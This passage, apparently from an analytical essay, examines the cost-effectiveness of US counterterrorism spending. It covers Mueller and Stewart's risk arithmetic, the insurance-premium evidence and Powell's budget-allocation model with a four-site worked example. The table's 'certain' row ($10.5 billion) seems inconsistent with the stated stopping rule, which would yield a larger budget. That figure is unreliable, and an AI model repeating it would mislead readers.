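| Nuclear explosion in New York | $5 trillion | 0.03, or one every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart write that the added $75 billion in spending would have to stop 1,667 Times Square-type attacks a year, more than four a day. By their own arithmetic, this number is too high. If the spending removes 45% of the risk, it stops 750 of the 1,667 attacks, and at $100 million each, the prevented losses equal the full $75 billion. That is still about two attacks a day, far above anything in the historical record.

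#### Replies

One reply is that a government should add these dangers together, because it faces them all at once. The spending pays for itself if attacks of every kind would otherwise cost an average of $167 billion a year. Suppose that without any protection there would be a hundred Times Square-type attacks and one London-type attack every year, an attack like that of 11 September every ten years, and a nuclear explosion once a century. The average loss would be $85 billion a year, about half of what is needed. If the nuclear explosion were three times as likely, the spending would pay for itself. The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Mueller and Stewart answer that anyone worried about nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it, rather than tens of billions a year on general protection.

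Supporters of the spending can also argue that attacks are rare because of it. Mueller and Stewart reply that terrorism would have to kill more than 3,000 people a year in the United States to reach the level of risk that regulators usually find unacceptable. They judge that all the plots exposed there since 2001 would have killed far fewer, even if every one had succeeded. This is good evidence about attempted plots, but it leaves out any that defences deterred.

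Their evidence from insurance is less convincing. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541. They infer that insurers put the chance of an attack below one in 30,000 a year. But the federal government had agreed to bear part of insurers' terrorism losses, so premiums could be lower than the full risk would require.

Mueller and Stewart think strengthened cockpit doors may be worth their cost, but air marshals are not. They estimate that protecting an ordinary office building would be worthwhile only if a sizable attack on it were a thousand times more likely. Displacement would usually strengthen their case against protecting such a building, since some of the harm prevented there would happen somewhere else.

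### How large should the budget be?

Powell's basic model cannot settle this dispute because it takes the budget as given. The right total depends directly on the chance of an attack, but the model's optimal division of the money is the same whether an attack is certain or has a one in a thousand chance. A lower chance reduces the expected loss at every site in the same proportion, so the attacker's best targets stay the same.

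Suppose the four sites are worth $100 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $10 billion, and the defender can spend $50 million a year to lower the attacker's expected payoff from one site by $1 billion. The defender follows the equalising rule and stops when the next unit of protection would save less than it costs.

| Chance of an attack each year | Best annual budget | Sites protected |
|---|---|---|
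| Certain | $10.5 billion | all four |
| 1 in 8 | $4 billion | first two |
| 1 in 15 | $2 billion | first only |
| 1 in 25 | nothing | none |

A defender can thus follow Powell's rule exactly and still spend far too much, or set the right total and waste it on the wrong sites. Models without a fixed budget, such as Bier's, avoid overspending by including the cost of defence along with the damage, but they require an estimate of how likely an attack is. Brown and colleagues would have policy makers choose the total from a graph of damage against budget.

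Decision-makers need at least a rough probability of attack. Mueller and Stewart searched the department's reports for one and found only words such as "high", "imminent" and "persistent".
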